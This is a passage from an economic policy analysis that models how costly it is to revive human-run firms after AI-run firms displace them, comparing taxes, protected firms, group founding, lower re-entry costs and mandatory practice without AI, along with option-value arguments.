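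### Why recorded revivals make return look cheap

The costs recorded in these cases are probably lower than is typical, because the sample favors successful revivals. A revived craft leaves companies, audits and annual reports to study, while revivals that failed, or that nobody thought worth the money, usually leave no records.

The bias can be large. Suppose half of all lost practices would cost $100,000 each to revive and the other half $460,000. Suppose also that each practice has one potential founder, and that the most a founder would pay follows the same exponential distribution in both groups, with an average of $100,000. Founders would pay for 37% of the cheaper revivals but only 1% of the more expensive ones. Someone who studied only the successful revivals would find an average cost of about $110,000, although the average over all lost practices is $280,000.

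Most of the returns also happened while people who knew the work were still alive. Swiss watchmakers had never stopped making mechanical watches, the Norwegian doctors were the same people before and after, and Klarna hired workers who already had the skills. The NNSA had lost nearly all its experts, but less than thirty years earlier. Tasmania is the only case in which every practitioner had been dead for centuries, and archaeologists disagree about whether the skill was lost at all. The evidence is weakest for long absences, which matter most to a claim of irreversibility.

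None of these cases include the cost of the same return after both a short and a long absence, so we can't tell from them whether K keeps rising or levels off. The Colombian exporters come closest, and their costs leveled off within a few years while other exporters were still in business. Fogbank gives a cost for only one absence, of roughly one to two decades, which is consistent with K having stopped rising by 2000 or still rising then.

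## Using the model to compare ways of keeping return possible

The recorded revivals mostly relied on people who still knew the work, which is a reason to act before the last human-run firm closes. A government could tax AI-run firms, keep a few human-run firms going, start many new ones at once, lower the re-entry cost K, or require managers to practice without AI. These measures change different quantities in the model, and some stop working if the AI advantage keeps growing.

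### Reducing the AI advantage

A tax on AI-run firms or a subsidy for human-run ones lowers r. If r falls from 1.05 to 1.02 and both types enter at the same low rate, the industry is all-human 12% of the time in the long run instead of 0.8%. A lone human-run firm's chance of taking over rises from 0.038% to 0.32%, so the expected cost of a full recovery by single entries falls from 2,610 K to about 312 K.

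Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, derive how large such an incentive must be when players copy by pairwise comparison. In terms of firms, their formula is

θ = Δ + ln[ω / (1 − ω)] / [β(N − 1)],

where θ is the yearly subsidy per human-run firm, Δ is the extra profit of an AI-run firm, ω is the target for the all-human share of time, and β is how strongly profit sways decisions. In the running example, 59% of Δ is enough for the 12% share. A share of 50% takes all of Δ, and 99% takes 1.95 times Δ. Doubling a subsidy that only cancels the AI advantage would therefore make the industry all-human almost all the time.

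The total cost depends on how many firms receive the subsidy. Duong and colleagues consider a mixed scheme that rewards one type or penalizes the other, whichever is cheaper at the time. In their model, penalties cost money to impose, whereas a tax on AI-run firms would bring in revenue.

However, a lower r does little to shorten the wait. With one founding per century, the expected time until there are twenty human-run firms falls only from 3,300 years to about 2,400, because the subsidy helps existing firms and there are none when the wait begins.

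### Keeping a few human-run firms

A government could instead guarantee a minimum number of human-run firms and replace any that close. The count then never reaches zero, so nobody has to pay K, but the guarantee requires a subsidy every year.

*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (Nakajima and Masuda, 2013) analyzes a Moran process in which some members, called zealots, never change type, whatever they earn. Here, the zealots are protected firms. If they all belong to one type and the other type never re-enters, the zealots' type always takes over eventually. The takeover is fast if r is below 1 plus the ratio of protected to ordinary firms. Above that threshold, the time to takeover grows exponentially with the size of the industry.

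Five protected firms among a hundred are just enough when r is 1.05, since 5/95 is 0.053. Their equations give the following times for an industry where all the other firms start out AI-run:

| Protected firms | Years until 20 are human-run | Years until all 100 are |
|---|---|---|
| None, with one founding per century | 3,300 | 260,000 |
| 1 | 270 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 36 | 800 |

A single protected firm has such a large effect because founders can copy it at any time. When every other firm is AI-run, a newcomer copies it with probability 0.95%, almost ten times the re-entry rate of 0.1%. In a large industry, M protected firms sustain about M/(r − 1) other human-run firms, or about twenty per protected firm when r is 1.05.

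The last column assumes that nobody founds an AI-run firm once all such firms have gone. In *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) analyze the case where both types have committed members and neither type has an advantage. If each type has one committed firm, every possible number of human-run firms among the uncommitted firms is equally likely in the long run. A few owners who would never put people in charge could therefore prevent a full recovery, though they could not eliminate the protected human-run firms.

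### The subsidy against the bill

Protection costs money every year, while the re-entry bill comes later and perhaps never. Suppose there is a probability q that in fifty years the public will want human-run firms back throughout the industry. The fair comparison is with the cheapest way of returning, which is to found all hundred at once for 100 K, or $23 million if K is $230,000. At an interest rate i, protecting M firms at s dollars each for T years breaks even when

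M · s · [(1 + i)^T − 1] / i = q · 100 K.

If an AI-run firm earns $105,000 a year and a human-run one earns $100,000, a protected firm needs a subsidy of $5,000 a year. At 3% interest, five such subsidies add up to $2.8 million over fifty years. They are worth paying if q is above 12%, or above 6% if K would double in the meantime. If r were 2, each firm would need $100,000 a year and the total would be $56 million, which is more than the bill for bringing human-run firms back, even if the public were certain to want them. Using the bill of 2,610 K for single entries would lower the break-even probability for the $5,000 subsidies to only 0.5%, which makes protection look much better than it is.

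### Would protected firms stay competent?

The calculation assumes that founders copy protected firms as readily as other human-run firms. Zealots in the model keep their type regardless of performance, but a real firm with a guaranteed income could become lax and so be copied less. If founders copied protected firms only half as readily, each protected firm would sustain ten other human-run firms instead of twenty.

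Five firms may also be too few to maintain difficult skills. Henrich's disputed formula implies that five firms with twenty managers each could sustain a skill with a difficulty ratio of 5 but not one with a ratio of 7.

A government could reduce the first problem by protecting the number of human-run firms instead of particular firms. It could pay each one the same fixed amount, let badly run ones fail, and invite new founders to replace them while there are still other human-run firms to copy. It would also have to check that people actually overrule the software, because otherwise an owner could collect the subsidy by employing a manager who approves everything without reading it.

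### Founding many firms, and making each one cheaper

Founding firms in a group works better when r is also lower. Fifty human-run firms that start together have an 8.0% chance of taking over when r is 1.05 and a 27% chance when r is 1.02. The expected cost falls from about 620 K to 185 K.

Archives and training programs lower K itself. With the earlier distribution of enthusiasts, halving K from $230,000 to $115,000 raises the re-entry rate from 0.1% to 0.32%. Someone then founds a human-run firm every 32 years on average, and the wait for twenty firms falls to roughly 1,000 years.

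Park and colleagues recommend documentation, training and apprenticeships that keep ε, the capacity to relearn a skill from nothing, above about 0.10. By their equation, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 halves the time needed to get from zero to half of full capability. The ten trainee managers in the earlier example would reach that point in four and a half years instead of nine, which would save about $2.3 million. But documentation alone is unlikely to keep ε that high, because much of a manager's skill may be tacit.

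### Requiring practice without AI

Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. Their 100 simulated people start with an average capability of about 0.8 and work alongside an AI system with a capability of 0.9. After 200 steps, their capability is:

| Tasks done without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
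| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper describes the 20% rule as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct relative to 0.159. But people still lose more than half of their initial capability under that rule, and only the 40% rule keeps them above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. The simulation also holds AI capability fixed. On the paper's benchmark measure, which it regards as an upper bound, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had already reached 0.96 in April 2025.

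Productivity falls by an estimated 20% on practice days, so one such day in five would reduce output by about 4%. If only human-run firms had to comply with a practice rule and founders responded fully to the lost output, r would rise from 1.05 to about 1.09, and the cost of a full recovery by single entries would rise from 2,610 K to about 83,000 K. A rule meant to preserve human management could therefore speed up its disappearance unless a subsidy made up for the lost output.

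Huang and Vishnoi consider three ways to get people to choose to practice. In one, people cut their reliance on AI twice as fast when it does worse than they do. In another, people attach an extra penalty λ to every task they delegate, for example because they value keeping their skills. In the third, a teacher catches some AI-generated work and grades its errors more harshly. All three enlarge the set of starting points from which people end up with full skill. The analysis concerns individual learners with stylized behavior, so applying it to managers is a guess.

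As AI approaches perfection, someone who reacts to its failures has almost nothing to react to, and the teacher has almost no errors to penalize. But the extra cost still works even if the AI is perfect, and with λ = 0.1, people whose skill is above 0.68 delegate less over time.

In aviation, some manual flying practice is compulsory and some is voluntary. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a binding rule from the US aviation regulator, requires airlines to train pilots in manual handling, including recovery from stalls. For everyday flights, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) only encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit. It leaves the decision to the captain and advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they are based on scientific evidence.

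Park and colleagues overstate this guidance when they call it "effectively" a mandatory practice policy. A closer equivalent to the binding rule would be a regular drill in which managers run the company, or a simulation of it, with the AI switched off. This would reduce output less than one day in five would, but nobody seems to have tested how much management skill it would preserve.

### What it is worth to wait

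So far, the case for protection rests on saving K, but economists studying land use found a separate reason to delay an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that decision-makers who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying such a commitment.

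*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the two-period version. When this is applied to firms, a government decides today whether to let the last human-run firms close. Keeping them costs $4 million in the first period. At the start of the second, everybody learns whether human management is still needed. There is a 30% chance that it is, and having these firms is then worth $20 million after costs. Otherwise, keeping them for another period would lose $10 million.

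On average, keeping them in the second period is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −$1 million. A government that looks only at this average closes them now. But one that waits can keep them if they turn out to be needed and close them if not, which is worth 0.3 × 20 = $6 million. After the first-period cost, waiting leaves a gain of $2 million. The option value is

E[max(keep, close)] − max(E[keep], E[close]) = 6 − 0 = $6 million.

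It can never be negative, because choosing after the facts are known is at least as good as choosing before.

This assumes that closure is final. If the government could bring the firms back in the second period at a cost of B, keeping them now would be worth only 30% of B, up to the same $6 million. It should then pay the $4 million only if B is above about $13.3 million. Uncertainty therefore justifies preserving human-run firms only if bringing them back would be expensive.

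When and how information arrives also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that information in Arrow and Fisher's scenario arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, it may depend on use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators discover harms only through use, faster adoption is generally better because the harms surface sooner. Economic Policy's summary of that study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that the argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about risks over time.

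Protecting a minimum number of human-run firms avoids much of this conflict. If five firms in a hundred are kept human-run, the other 95 can adopt AI and reveal its faults, and the five provide a comparison that would otherwise be missing.

### The case against preservation

Protection costs more than the subsidy, because protected firms also attract imitators. Suppose firms are copied in proportion to their output, so that an AI-run firm produces r times as much as a human-run one. Five protected firms and their imitators then reduce the output of a hundred-firm industry by about 5% in the long run, whatever the value of r. When r is 1.05, nearly all firms end up human-run, and each produces slightly less than an AI-run firm would. When r is 2, only about ten are human-run, but each produces half as much as an AI-run firm.

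Critics of Critch's argument would add that these measures are unnecessary, because owners can replace the systems that manage their firms. Courts can make owners pay for harm, and in a separate paper Gans finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance. Customers who care about human management can pay for it. If these controls work, human managers are only one way to run a business, and subsidizing them protects the jobs of people who do it worse than AI systems.

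But each of these controls has a weak point. Owners can replace a management system only if they can tell that it is failing, and in Critch's account they have stopped checking. Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm, but damages cannot restore a skill that no one has any more. Customers cannot buy from a human-run firm when none exists. Their willingness to pay might persuade a founder to start one, but that founder would face K and have to guess at demand.

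These replies justify keeping some people who can judge and run a firm, but not keeping human-run firms in every industry. Auditors, regulators and owners who regularly practiced management might be enough. Where AI-run firms perform worse, as AI-run shops and cafés mostly did in 2026, human-run firms need no protection.

### If the advantage keeps growing

The next table compares the measures at three values of r. The tax is set to lower r from 1.05 to 1.02, and it does not change as the AI advantage grows.

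| | r = 1.05 | r = 1.10 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery by single entries, no measure | 2,610 K | 138,000 K | 10^30 K |
| The same, with the tax | 312 K | 11,000 K | 7 × 10^28 K |
| The same, with K halved and no tax | 1,305 K | 69,000 K | 6 × 10^29 K |
| Chance that fifty firms founded at once take over | 8.0% | 0.8% | 1 in 10^15 |
| Human-run firms sustained by five protected ones, including themselves | 100 | 55 | 10 |

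A fixed tax soon becomes too small. At r = 1.10, the bill with the tax is four times the bill at r = 1.05 without it. Lower re-entry costs and group entry fail because the new firms die out again, however little it cost them to start.

Only the protected minimum keeps human-run firms from disappearing at every value of r, because it doesn't require them to win. But it sustains fewer imitators as r rises, and the annual subsidy per firm increases from $5,000 to $100,000 when r reaches 2. If a government cut the subsidy at that point, it would lose the firms when they are hardest to bring back.
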